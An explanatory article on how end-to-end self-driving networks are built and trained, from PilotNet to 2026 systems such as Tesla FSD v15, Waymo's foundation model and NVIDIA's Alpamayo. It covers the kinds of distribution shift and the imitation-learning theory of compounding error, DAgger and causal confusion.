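# How end-to-end self-driving networks behave when road scenes differ from their training data

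## How an end-to-end driving network works and what it learns from

An end-to-end driving network is a single trained system that turns camera images and other sensor readings into steering and speed, or into a path for the car to follow. Most of these networks learn by imitation. Engineers record people driving, then adjust the network until its output matches what the drivers did. The idea dates from the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University steered a vehicle with a small network called ALVINN. It has since reached consumer cars. Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to its supervised driving software in autumn 2026, according to 苏 (2026), *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*.

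A network trained by imitation learns to drive from recordings of human driving. When a road resembles those in the recordings, many human examples constrain the network's output. The network still produces an output on unfamiliar roads, but training has done very little to determine what it should be. How good that output tends to be depends on the network's internal structure, what the recordings contain and how the new scene differs from them.

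### Modular and end-to-end systems

The older way to build a self-driving car is as a modular system. A perception module turns sensor data into a list of objects, lanes and traffic lights. A prediction module estimates where each road user will go, a planning module picks a path (often with hand-written rules), and a controller converts the path into steering and pedal commands. Separate teams can build and test these modules because data passes between them in fixed formats. For example, the planning module might receive a pedestrian as a box with a position, a size and a speed. It then misses any information that the format has no field for, such as the fact that the pedestrian is looking at a phone.

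*End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, defines an end-to-end system as a fully differentiable program that takes raw sensor data and produces a plan or control actions. "Differentiable" means that it is possible to calculate how a small change to any number inside the program would change the final error. Training uses these calculations to adjust every layer, including those that process pixels, to reduce the driving error. In a modular system, by contrast, engineers tune the object detector for detection accuracy and the planner for safety and comfort, and these goals may not align.

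Chen and colleagues point out that several of the best end-to-end networks have distinct perception, prediction and planning stages with readable outputs, and that they count as end-to-end because one training process optimises all the stages.

### PilotNet, the simplest example

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a network from the chip maker NVIDIA that is small enough to explain layer by layer. The paper calls the system DAVE-2, and NVIDIA later named it PilotNet.

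The network takes one image from a forward-facing camera, 66 pixels high and 200 wide, in three planes (one for brightness, two for colour). A fixed layer rescales the pixel values. Five convolutional layers then slide small filters across the image and record where patterns occur. The first three use 5×5 filters and move two pixels at a time, which roughly halves the image's height and width at each layer. The last two use 3×3 filters and move one pixel at a time. The final convolutional layer outputs 1,152 numbers, which three fully connected layers, of 100, 50 and 10 units, reduce to a single output. The network has about 250,000 adjustable parameters, nearly half of them in the first fully connected layer.

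The output is the steering command, expressed as $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius in metres. The team chose the inverse because the radius of a straight line is infinite, whereas $1/r$ passes smoothly through zero. A left turn with a 50-metre radius is −0.02, straight ahead is 0, and the matching right turn is +0.02. Training minimises the mean squared error between this output and the human's command:

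$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f_\theta(x_i)-\frac{1}{r_i}\right)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $1/r_i$ is the command paired with it, and $\theta$ is the network's parameters. This method is behaviour cloning, which is supervised training of a network to reproduce an expert's actions in recorded scenes. PilotNet's training data had no labels for lanes or road edges.

By 28 March 2016 the team had collected about 72 hours of driving data. Most of it came from central New Jersey, with some highway driving from Illinois, Michigan, Pennsylvania and New York. The recordings covered day and night, fog, rain and snow. The team kept only the stretches in which the driver stayed in a lane, sampled ten frames a second, and raised the share of frames showing curves so that the network would not just learn to drive straight. They also added artificially shifted and rotated images, paired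 with steering commands that would return the car to the lane.

Before any road test they ran the network in a simulator made from recorded video. It gave the network a frame, computed where the resulting steering command would have taken the car, and warped the next frame to fit that position. Whenever the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. The team assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, and defined

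$$\text{autonomy}=\left(1-\frac{6n}{T}\right)\times 100\%$$

for $n$ interventions in a test of $T$ seconds. Ten interventions in 600 seconds use up 60 seconds, so the autonomy is $(1-60/600)\times 100\% = 90\%$.

A score of 90% still means that a person has to take over once a minute. On real roads, the team reported about 98% for a typical drive from Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. If each takeover counts as six seconds, 98% means one takeover every five minutes. The car also drove ten miles of the Garden State Parkway with no takeovers. But the simulator's routes, which covered about 100 miles, and the typical drive were both in Monmouth County, in the part of the state that supplied most of the training data. So these figures measure how well PilotNet kept its lane on roads much like those it had learned from, and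 give little evidence of how it would do on other roads.

NVIDIA continued to develop the design. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski et al., 2020) describes a network that outputs a path instead of a single steering value. NVIDIA reported that a later version averaged about 500 km of highway driving between disengagements, and suggested using the network as one layer alongside systems with more sensors and maps.

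In the 2016 paper, the team also gave the trained network a picture of an unpaved road and a picture of a forest with no road. Activity in the first two layers traced the outline of the unpaved road, but was mostly noise for the forest. PilotNet's last layer always outputs a single number, and no value means "there is no road here", so the network gave a turning radius for the forest too.

A follow-up, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017), examined which parts of an image determine the steering. Lane markings, road edges and other cars mattered most, and moving those pixels sideways changed the steering almost as much as moving the entire image. On ordinary roads, the network relied on roughly the same features a driver would. The results do not establish what it relies on when lane markings are missing.

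### What later networks added

PilotNet is not given a destination. At a crossroads, the same image may be paired with a left turn, a right turn or neither, depending on where the recorded driver was heading, and a network trained on images alone cannot tell these cases apart. Later designs therefore also take a route command, which is either an instruction such as "turn left" or a point on the map to aim for. They also use several cameras, and some add lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

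Each camera on a car has its own perspective, and one lorry may be split across two images. Many networks therefore combine features from all the cameras in a bird's-eye view, which is a grid laid over the ground around the car. A typical grid has 200 by 200 cells of about half a metre each. Planning is easier on this grid because distances on it correspond to real distances on the ground. However, the network learns how images relate to the ground for a particular arrangement of cameras, so mounting them differently can make the mapping less accurate.

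The bird's-eye view also suits auxiliary outputs, which the network predicts in addition to the path. TransFuser, which researchers in Tübingen published in 2021 and later extended, takes camera images and a lidar scan seen from above and processes them in two parallel branches. The branches exchange information at several stages through a transformer, a type of network layer that can relate any part of one input to any part of another. The network then predicts a few future positions of the car, called waypoints, and a simple controller steers along them. The extended version also learned to predict depth, object classes, a map and the boxes around vehicles. TransFuser learned to drive from a program that drove in a simulator with access to the true position of everything.

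UniAD, developed by a group at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and partner institutions in 2023, is structured more like a modular system. It builds a bird's-eye view from six cameras and passes it through stages that track road users, draw the lanes, forecast motion and predict which cells of the grid other traffic will occupy, before a last stage plans the path. The stages mostly exchange learned feature vectors, which carry more information than boxes and speeds, and training runs through all the stages. After the network plans a path, a small optimisation step moves it away from cells that the network expects to be occupied. Auxiliary outputs like these require a lot of human labelling, but they provide a denser training signal than steering alone and can be inspected after a mistake.

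Some networks output steering and pedal values, while others output waypoints. Steering and pedal values are easy to record, but Chen and colleagues note in their survey that a network trained on them becomes specialised to one vehicle's dynamics. Waypoints transfer better between vehicles but need a separate controller. The survey found no clear difference in performance between the two.

Networks differ more in the planning head, the last part of the network, which turns internal features into an action or a path. The simplest head uses regression to predict a single answer, as PilotNet does. Its weakness comes from the squared error, which is lowest at the average of the recorded actions. If a van stands in the middle of a wide road, and half of the recorded drivers passed 1.5 metres to its left and half passed 1.5 metres to its right, the average path runs into the van.

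A diffusion head avoids the averaging. It refines random noise into a plausible path over several learned steps. Different starting noise gives different paths, so the head can produce both a path that passes on the left and one that passes on the right. Running all the steps is too slow for a moving car, so DiffusionDrive (2024) cut them to two by starting near typical human paths.

The remaining approach is to score candidate paths. A separate procedure supplies the candidates, the network assigns each a cost or a probability, and the car follows the best one. Chen and colleagues describe a common method in which training pushes the cost of the human driver's path below the cost of the others. VADv2 (2024) chooses from 4,096 paths drawn from recorded driving. Engineers can remove candidates that break a firm rule, which is hard to do with regression. However, the car can never perform a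 manoeuvre that the set lacks, and in unusual situations it may need a rare one, such as reversing a long way or mounting a kerb.

Vision-language-action models are the most recent type of end-to-end driving network. Developers start with a large model already trained on images and text, much of it from the internet, and train it further to produce driving paths, sometimes with a written explanation. They hope the general training will cover things that driving records rarely contain. For example, the model may have been trained on thousands of pictures of flooded streets before it is trained to drive. This knowledge may not affect the path, however, and a sensible explanation is weak evidence that it did, because the model can produce good text and a bad path. Another approach, which takes less computation, is to use frozen foundation features. These are image features from a large, generally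 trained vision model whose weights stay unchanged while the driving part is trained.

Driving networks no longer learn only by imitation. In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions and receives rewards, such as for making progress without a collision. Chen and colleagues found that almost all such work on driving was confined to simulation, and they found no network trained purely by reinforcement that could compete with those trained by imitation. Developers now tend to use reinforcement learning as the final stage of training.

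### Production systems in 2025 and 2026

Tesla's FSD is the best-known end-to-end system on public roads, and its makers have described it mainly in talks. In a February talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Ashok Elluswamy (2026), who heads the company's AI team, lists the network's inputs as video from eight cameras, navigation instructions, the car's speed and steering state, and audio. He estimates that 30 seconds of input history contains roughly two billion tokens, or small pieces of data, which the network must reduce to two numbers, the next steering and acceleration commands.

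Version 15 of Tesla's FSD began to reach its first customers on 21 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, quotes release notes that describe an upgrade to "every part of the end-to-end driving network". The part that turns images into features is new. Tesla trained it on millions of internet videos and also uses it in its Robotaxi service and its Optimus humanoid robot. IT之家's *马斯克称特斯拉FSD v15实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026), citing earlier statements by Elluswamy, reports that the network has grown from about 1 billion to about 10 billion parameters and links prediction and control more closely. The new network is about 40,000 times the size of PilotNet. Navigation has also begun to move into the learned part. The car draws on routes that other Teslas took, for now only near the start and end of a trip. Tesla also claims a 25-fold improvement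 in critical interventions but gives no starting figure, as Nedelea observes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*.

Tesla's public descriptions do not include a separately designed planner that can overrule the network, so of the large systems Tesla's comes closest to being purely end-to-end. In an updated version of the talk in June, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy described auxiliary outputs such as vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries, which engineers use to find out why an action went wrong. He also mentioned two onboard computers, each with a copy of the networks, that cross-check each other. This protects well against a failed chip but much less against an unfamiliar scene, because copies of one network are liable to make the same mistake.

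Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published both a research model and a description of its deployed system. The research model, EMMA, from October 2024, adapts Google's Gemini model to take camera images, a route instruction and the car's recent motion, and to write out the future path as text. Waymo acknowledged that EMMA could handle only a few frames at a time, used no lidar or radar, and needed too much computing for easy use in a car. The deployed system, which Waymo described in December 2025, uses a foundation model with two input branches. One is a fast branch that combines camera, lidar and radar data, and the other is a vision-language model for scenes that need interpretation, such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates paths. Training signals pass through the whole model, but it also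 represents objects and road elements explicitly, and a separate validation layer in the car checks each path before the car follows it.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo is a family of vision-language-action models. The first, whose weights NVIDIA released in January 2026, has about 10 billion parameters. It generates a short causal explanation of the scene ("slow down because a cyclist is merging") and produces a path with a diffusion-type head. NVIDIA added reinforcement learning, partly to make the explanation and the path agree. The company offers Alpamayo mainly as a teacher model for smaller models that can run on a car's computer. In the driving software NVIDIA supplies to Mercedes-Benz, an end-to-end network does the main driving while a classical, modular stack runs in parallel as a safety check.

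Wayve, founded in Britain in 2017, sells an end-to-end driving system to carmakers. Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview with Wayve's chief executive Alex Kendall, names Nissan as a customer. Nissan plans to combine Wayve's system with its own lidar-based perception. How far such additions act as an independent check will probably vary by car model. Wayve has published research on driving models that use language and on learned simulators, but much less about the network that carmakers will ship.

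A separate check is most useful when it fails under different conditions than the network does. Lidar can detect a solid object across the lane even if no training image contained one like it. But it won't catch the error if the network misreads a police officer's hand signals, because the resulting path may be free of obstacles and still wrong.

### The case for end-to-end training and the case for modules

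Developers who prefer end-to-end training usually begin by criticising hand-made interfaces. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* argues that these interfaces limit performance by restricting the flow of information, and Elluswamy argues that perception cannot pass on all of its uncertainty through a fixed format. In a written explanation reported by Teslarati, Elluswamy adds that gradients, the correction signals of training, flow from the controls back to the sensor inputs and so optimise the network as a whole. Bojarski and colleagues also expected end-to-end systems to be smaller, since a network trained for driving need not compute intermediate results that exist for human convenience.

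Another argument is that driving requires judgement. Elluswamy's favourite example is a large puddle on a two-lane road, where a rule to avoid puddles can conflict with a rule to stay out of the oncoming lane. Which rule should take priority depends on how far the car can see, whether anything is coming and how deep the water looks. Elluswamy thinks it is hopeless to write down such trade-offs one by one, and expects a network to learn them from drivers who face them daily. The talks also cite a single network's predictable response time as a practical benefit. Kendall argues on commercial grounds that one general network can serve many vehicles and applications, whereas separate networks would overload the company.

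These arguments come from people with a product to sell, and the accompanying clips are chosen successes. Still, the point about interfaces is sound in principle. Chen and colleagues make it independently, noting that errors from one module can add up in the next and that hand-written planning rules often fail to cover the variety of real traffic.

Tampuu and Matiisen (2020) say the major advantage of modular pipelines is that engineers can identify which module caused unexpected behaviour, but concede that these pipelines are costly to build and maintain. Elluswamy grants that modules are easier to debug. Engineers can also test modules separately, for example by measuring how often a detector misses pedestrians at night without having to drive a car. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argued in 2016 that end-to-end training also needs far more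 examples to reach the same reliability.

Neither design is automatically better at handling unfamiliar scenes. A modular planner can follow a rule such as "brake for any solid object of unknown type", which covers objects that nobody foresaw. But the rule applies only if the perception module detects the object, and in modern modular cars that module is itself a network trained on its own set of recordings. If it has learned to detect cars, lorries and pedestrians, it may still miss an overturned trailer. Separate modules make such a failure easier to locate but do not prevent it. An end-to-end network may react to the trailer using cues that no engineer thought to encode, such as other drivers swerving, or it may not react at all, and it is hard to predict which.

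### The training distribution and five kinds of shift

Behaviour cloning has a general form that covers PilotNet and its successors. The network $\pi_\theta$ receives a situation $s$ and should reproduce the expert's action $a$. Training looks for parameters that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\;\ell\big(\pi_\theta(s),a\big),$$

the average over the data set $D$ of a loss $\ell$ that measures the distance between the network's action and the expert's. The training distribution is the range and relative frequency of the scenes and situations in $D$.

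How often a scene appears in the training data matters as much as the range of scenes, because the formula is an average. If one frame in 10,000 shows a school bus unloading, and the network's steering or braking error on that frame is ten times its usual size, the squared error is a hundred times the usual. This raises the average loss by only about 1%. A network can therefore have a near-perfect training loss and still handle school buses badly.

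Developers know this and change how often each kind of scene appears in the training data. The PilotNet team raised the share of curves. Tesla does this on a larger scale, and Elluswamy says that its fleet could supply 500 years of driving every day, nearly all of it dull, so the cars detect unusual events, such as encounters with school buses and fire engines, and the company collects those. The makers of production networks thus deliberately choose a mix of scenes quite unlike the mix on the road, and they do not publish what they chose. Outsiders can usually only guess whether a scene was new to FSD.

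Distribution shift is any difference between the scenes a network encounters in use and its training distribution. An input is out-of-distribution if it is rare in the training data or absent from them, which is a matter of degree. A new combination of familiar parts can also be out-of-distribution. For example, the training data may include snow and roundabouts but no snow-covered roundabouts. The table separates five kinds of shift because we can often infer little about one kind from evidence about another.

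| Kind of shift | What differs from the training data | Example on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | How a familiar place or object looks | Low sun on wet asphalt hides the lane markings of an ordinary street |
| Road layout | The geometry of the road and its junctions | A five-exit roundabout confronts a network whose recordings come from a city of right-angled crossings |
| Objects and behaviour of others | What is on the road, or what it does | A mattress slides off the roof of the car in front |
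| Sensors | How the car records the scene | A garage replaces the windscreen and leaves the camera tilted by two degrees |
| The car's own errors | Where the car has put itself | The car has drifted half onto the verge, where no recorded driver ever was |

In real cases, several of these differences occur together. Moving a car from Arizona to Norway changes the light, the road surface, the signs and the habits of other drivers all at once. If the car drives badly there, researchers can't tell from that result alone which change caused it. To separate the causes, they need pairs of scenes that differ in only one respect, which is a large part of why they use simulators.

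The correct action can differ between scenes that look the same. Most of the United States allows a right turn at a red light after a stop, but New York City generally forbids it. A network cannot learn the difference from more images of similar junctions unless some input indicates which city the car is in.

Unlike the other kinds of shift, shift caused by the car's own errors can occur on an ordinary road. The network learns from situations that arise in an expert's driving, but in use its own actions affect what the cameras record next. A slight steering error puts the car a little off centre, in a position that the training recordings seldom contain, where another error is more likely. Researchers call this process compounding error. Chen and colleagues call the mismatch between training and use covariate shift, and list it as one of the two common problems of behaviour cloning.

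The other is causal confusion, in which a network learns to act on a signal that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. Elluswamy gives the example of a car that brakes because tree branches are shaking. If branches happened to shake in many recordings where the driver braked for something else, the training loss does not penalize the false rule. The false rule and the true one lead to the same action in the recorded scenes, and to different actions only under distribution shift, when the signal and the real cause no longer occur together.

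### How researchers test the networks, and who watches the road

In an open-loop test, the network receives recorded data, and its output does not change what it receives next. A researcher plays back a recorded drive, has the network output a path at each moment, and measures how far that path is from the one the human took, for instance in metres after three seconds. These tests are cheap to run and use real images. They can show that a network's output changes when fog or a strange object enters the picture, but not how its errors compound, because the recording puts the car back on the human's path at every frame. They also penalise safe choices that differ from the human's.

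In a closed-loop test the network drives, so its actions affect what input it receives next. PilotNet's video simulator was an early, limited example. It warped each recorded frame as if everything below the horizon were flat ground, which distorted cars, trees and buildings, and the other cars in the footage moved as recorded whatever PilotNet did. Later simulators such as CARLA, a free program widely used in research, generate the whole scene with computer graphics and let other traffic react. They can also run a privileged planner, which receives the true positions of objects from the simulator instead of sensor data. If the privileged planner handles a scene and a camera-based network does not, the problem is probably in perception, whereas if both fail, planning is a likelier cause.

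Computer graphics do not look quite like the real world, so a change from real to simulated images is itself a shift in appearance. Tesla and others now train a second network to act as the simulator by generating the next video frames from the current video and the car's action. Elluswamy, who regards evaluation as the hardest problem in the field, showed how Tesla uses this network to test newer software on an old failure. In one test, the generated street had the right pedestrian and dog but lacked the real street's stop sign. Elluswamy considered the sign unimportant for that test. But a learned simulator also has a training distribution, and it is least dependable for the rare scenes that testers most want from it.

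Tests on public roads are also closed-loop, and what they measure depends on where and how the car operates. A driving system's operational design domain is the set of places, roads, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. The company chooses this domain, which need not match the training distribution. A mattress on a motorway is inside the domain of any motorway system but may appear nowhere in its training data. A company may also have plenty of recordings from a city where it has no permission to operate. Waymo's service runs in particular cities, with cars that use several kinds of sensor to build a detailed 3D model of their surroundings, as Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes. Supervised FSD works across whole countries, and a wider domain brings more unfamiliar scenes.

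The wider domain is acceptable because there is a person in the driver's seat. In supervised use, a human watches the road at all times and must take over when the system errs. FSD v15 in customers' cars still requires this, according to 凤凰网科技's *特斯拉FSD V15首批推送* (2026). In driverless use, nobody in the car has that duty, and the system must handle an unfamiliar scene itself, even if only by stopping somewhere safe. Tesla also offers driverless rides. It began carrying passengers in Austin in September 2026 in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, according to 钛媒体's *让人类交出方向盘*. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reports that Tesla has promised unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in 2027.

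Driverless and supervised driving provide different evidence about the network. By the end of September 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had driven almost 3.2 million km without a driver, by 苏's account, while supervised customers in Europe alone had passed 160 million km. The supervised distance is fifty times larger and covers far more varied roads, but it reflects the combined performance of the network and an attentive human. When the human takes over early, nobody learns what the network would have done, and when no crash follows, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Driverless distance shows more clearly how the network and its onboard checks perform, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of roads.

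## What theory predicts about unfamiliar scenes

Most imitation learning theory deals with the distribution shift that a car causes through its own errors. Its theorems put an upper bound on how much a small error rate can worsen performance over a long drive. They mostly don't cover strange objects or new cities, for which researchers have only looser arguments.

### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived the best-known limit on how much a drive's total penalty can rise when the network steers instead of the expert. They treat a drive as $T$ decisions, each with a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). On the expert's own drives, the network picks a different action from the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of these decisions.

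Until the network first disagrees with the expert, the car is exactly where the expert would have taken it. So the probability that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$, the network's error rate on the expert's states at that step. From then on the car may be in states that the expert never visited, where training guarantees nothing. In the worst case step $t$ and every later step cost 1 each, which makes $T-t+1$ in all. Adding up over the drive gives

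$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of a drive, $\pi$ is the network and $\pi^*$ is the expert.

With $\varepsilon=0.00001$ and $T=1{,}000$, or 100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the bound is $1{,}000^2\times 0.00001=10$ mistaken steps. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected total would be $1{,}000\times 0.00001=0.01$. The chance of making any mistake is about 1% in both cases, but in the worst case one mistake makes every later step a mistake too. An average of about 500 steps would then be mistaken, so the expected total is nearer 5 than 10, but it is of the same order and also grows with the square of the distance. For a drive twice as long, the bound is 40, compared with 0.02 if errors do not spread.

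A learner does perform this badly on some problems. One is a sequence-prediction example by Matti Kääriäinen, in which an early mistake corrupts later predictions. With the values above, his formula gives about five mistaken steps.

A car on a road can usually recover from a mistake. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) advises reading $T$ as how long one mistake's effects can last, rather than as the number of decisions in the drive. An hour at ten decisions a second has 36,000 decisions, and the plain bound is 12,960 mistaken steps, which is too loose to be useful. If the car always gets back to normal within two seconds, each mistake leads to at most 20 mistaken steps, and the expected total is at most about 7.

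### Training on the network's own states

Training on more recordings of good driving does not necessarily reduce failures. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, tested behaviour cloning in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A linear controller received a 25-by-19-pixel image and set the steering five times a second. It kept falling off, even with extra laps from the human expert, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. Bagnell reports three to four failures a lap. He rules out an overly simple model as the cause, because a linear controller was good enough for this track, and overfitting, because the controller's error on human laps it had not trained on was close to its training error.

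The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Record the expert driving, and train a network on the recording.
2. Let the network drive. In every state it reaches, the expert supplies the action that they would have taken. The system records this action but does not carry it out.
3. Add the new pairs of states and actions to all the earlier ones, and train again.
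4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the network that does best in validation.

In early rounds the expert can make some of the driving decisions, because a poor network often drives into places a better one would never reach. In the kart game, with one lap of data per round, the controller almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

The linear bound follows from a comparison of hybrid drives, in which the network takes the first $t$ steps and the expert takes the rest. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the error rate on the states that the network itself visits, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert drives from then on. Moving the handover one step later adds at most $u$ times the probability of a disagreement at that step. Moving it from the start of the drive to the end therefore gives

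$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\varepsilon.$$

If the expert can recover within a few steps, as after drifting towards the kerb, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost is of order $T\varepsilon$, or 0.01 in the example. If the expert cannot recover, as after pulling out in front of a lorry, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is again quadratic in $T$. In that case $u$ stays large however many rounds of DAgger the network has been through.

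Comparing 10 with 0.01 also slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because $\varepsilon$ means different things in the two bounds. After DAgger, the network has to match the expert in awkward states as well as ordinary ones, and it may well make more errors there. According to Bagnell, either the enlarged learning problem becomes too hard to solve with a small error, or at least one of the networks trained during DAgger's rounds imitates the expert well. Labeling is also difficult on real roads, because people have to give the correct steering for a car they are not controlling, even as it heads off the road. Developers therefore use substitutes, such as PilotNet's artificially shifted images.

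### Later theorems, for and against plain imitation

For over a decade the quadratic bound was the standard theoretical reason to distrust behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that under certain conditions the length of the drive drops out altogether. The network must give a probability to every possible action, and training must minimise the logarithmic loss, which is large when the network gave a low probability to what the expert did. The same parameters must serve at every step. The total reward for a drive must lie between 0 and some $R$, however long the drive is. And some setting of the parameters must reproduce the expert exactly, a condition called realizability. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, and $n$ recorded drives,

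$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $J$ is reward instead of cost, $\hat\pi$ is the trained network, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies that training could have chosen from.

$T$ disappears because the proof bounds the probability that the network and expert disagree anywhere on a whole drive. This probability is the same whether the expert or the network is driving, since the two drives coincide up to the first disagreement. A drive with a disagreement loses at most $R$, so it is enough to make such drives rare, and the expert's recordings are a fair sample for that purpose. The result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who start from a given error rate per step, whereas Foster and colleagues start from the number of recorded drives. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R=T$ and the new bound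 grows linearly with $T$, whereas the older bound grows quadratically.

Foster and colleagues also show that, under these conditions, no interactive method such as DAgger can do better in every case. Experts who act differently in the same situation are harder to imitate. The error then shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and in the worst case, with rewards at every step, the number of drives needed is still quadratic in $T$.

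The paper's experiments mostly agree with the theorem. The imitator did no worse at controlling a simulated walking figure or playing an Atari game as the horizon grew from 50 to 500 steps. In a toy car game, where the car moves forward one cell at a time and can only stay in its lane or change lanes, results were slightly worse on longer routes, probably because these required a more complicated policy. But the imitator always had the same architecture as the expert network, so an exact copy was possible. According to the paper, instability likely does arise in practice, and the usual assumptions are too coarse to explain it.

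The argument also fails for steering because steering angles are continuous. If the human command is 0.0200 and the network's is 0.0201, they disagree. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can estimate a smooth function to within about $1/n$ and still match it exactly with probability zero. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is then 1, and both bounds that rely on exact matches are vacuous. A useful bound has to account for the size of an error and how fast it grows.

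It can grow exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues construct control problems that look harmless: the expert is smooth and predictable, and disturbances die out if nobody reacts to them. Yet for any method that returns a similarly smooth, predictable policy, there is a problem in the family on which the error while driving is at least a constant times

$$\min\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\ \text{a fixed ceiling}\},$$

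where $\varepsilon_n$ is roughly the error that a good learner can reach on the expert's own data. The factor $1.05^{T}$ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. If disturbances can grow by themselves, there are problems with a factor of $2^{T}$, and no method that learns from recordings alone escapes it.

In a simplified model, let $x$ be the car's deviation from the expert's track, and suppose the next deviation is either $1.1x+u$ or $-1.1x+u$, where $u$ is the network's correction. The expert stays at $x=0$, so the recordings are identical in both cases and the network can't learn from them which case applies. The correction $u=-1.1x$ removes the deviation at once in the first case. In the second case, the same correction turns $x$ into $-2.2x$, then $4.84x$, and so on. No correction that is a smooth function of $x$ near zero is safe in both cases.

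On one of the constructed systems, plain behaviour cloning performed worse as training went on, even while its error on held-out recordings fell. Random noise did better than every trained policy. Diffusion policies did better than plain cloning, and they improved further with action chunking, which means committing to several actions before looking again. Some driving networks use diffusion heads to avoid averaging two good paths, and these heads may therefore help even where there is only one. Better data also help, because even plain cloning has an error that grows only linearly with $T$ if the expert's states are spread widely enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both action chunking and broader data collection, on the grounds that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent the exponential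 growth.

### Which conditions resemble driving

Driving shares features with the settings of both theorems. Like the systems of Simchowitz and colleagues, it has continuous actions. VADv2 makes the choice discrete by scoring a fixed set of candidate paths, but the gap between the best candidate and the human's path is an error that can compound. As in the setting of Foster and colleagues, driving networks use the same parameters at every step, and it is reasonable to count a crash as one bounded loss that ends the trip.

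Of the theory's conditions, realizability, the assumption that the network is able to copy the expert, fits driving worst. A human driver turns their head, hears a siren and remembers the cyclist they overtook a minute ago. A network with lower-resolution images and a short memory cannot copy decisions that depend on this information. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that learners often cannot fully copy the expert in practice, and that a learner bound to make some mistakes has to interact with its environment to find out which ones are serious. Bagnell likewise calls the assumption far too strict in general.

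The exponential results depend on the learner not knowing how the system responds to its actions. Engineers know quite precisely how a car responds to steering on dry asphalt, and a network that outputs waypoints leaves the steering to a controller that can use this knowledge. Small errors also don't usually double at every step. A car that is one degree off course at 30 metres per second moves sideways by about half a metre each second, which is dangerous but steady. On ice or in a skid, the car's response is much less certain, and a deviation can grow faster as it gets larger. Other drivers' responses to the car are uncertain in all conditions.

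Ordinary drivers wander a little within the lane, so recordings contain many small deviations and the corrections that followed, but very few cars with two wheels on the verge. Errors probably stay under control within the range where drivers wander and can grow quickly outside it, but none of the theorems proves this for a real car.

All of these results also assume that the network drives in the same environment where the expert was recorded. A new city violates this assumption even before the network makes an error. The bounds still hold if $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the new city, but that rate can't be measured from the recordings. If it is 0.001 instead of 0.00001, the example drive has on average one mistaken step instead of 0.01, even with perfect recovery.

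### Causal confusion

Compounding error explains how a car gets into unfamiliar states. Causal confusion is one reason a network with an excellent training score can act so badly there. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which two identical networks learn from the same drives. One sees the road and a dashboard with an indicator that lights up when the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. The network that sees the dashboard drives worse because it learns to brake when the indicator is lit.

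Training does not correct the rule "brake if the indicator is lit" because the rule is almost always right on the training data. In a hypothetical minute of driving recorded at ten frames a second, the driver brakes once, for three seconds, and the indicator in each frame reflects what the driver was doing a tenth of a second earlier. The rule is wrong in only two of the 600 frames, when the braking starts and when it ends, so it is right 99.7% of the time. On the road, however, the network has to start braking by itself. Because the indicator is off, the network doesn't brake, so the indicator stays off.

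More input can make driving worse because each added input might correlate with the expert's actions without causing them. A network is especially likely to rely on a record of the recent past, since what a driver did a moment ago nearly always predicts what they do now.

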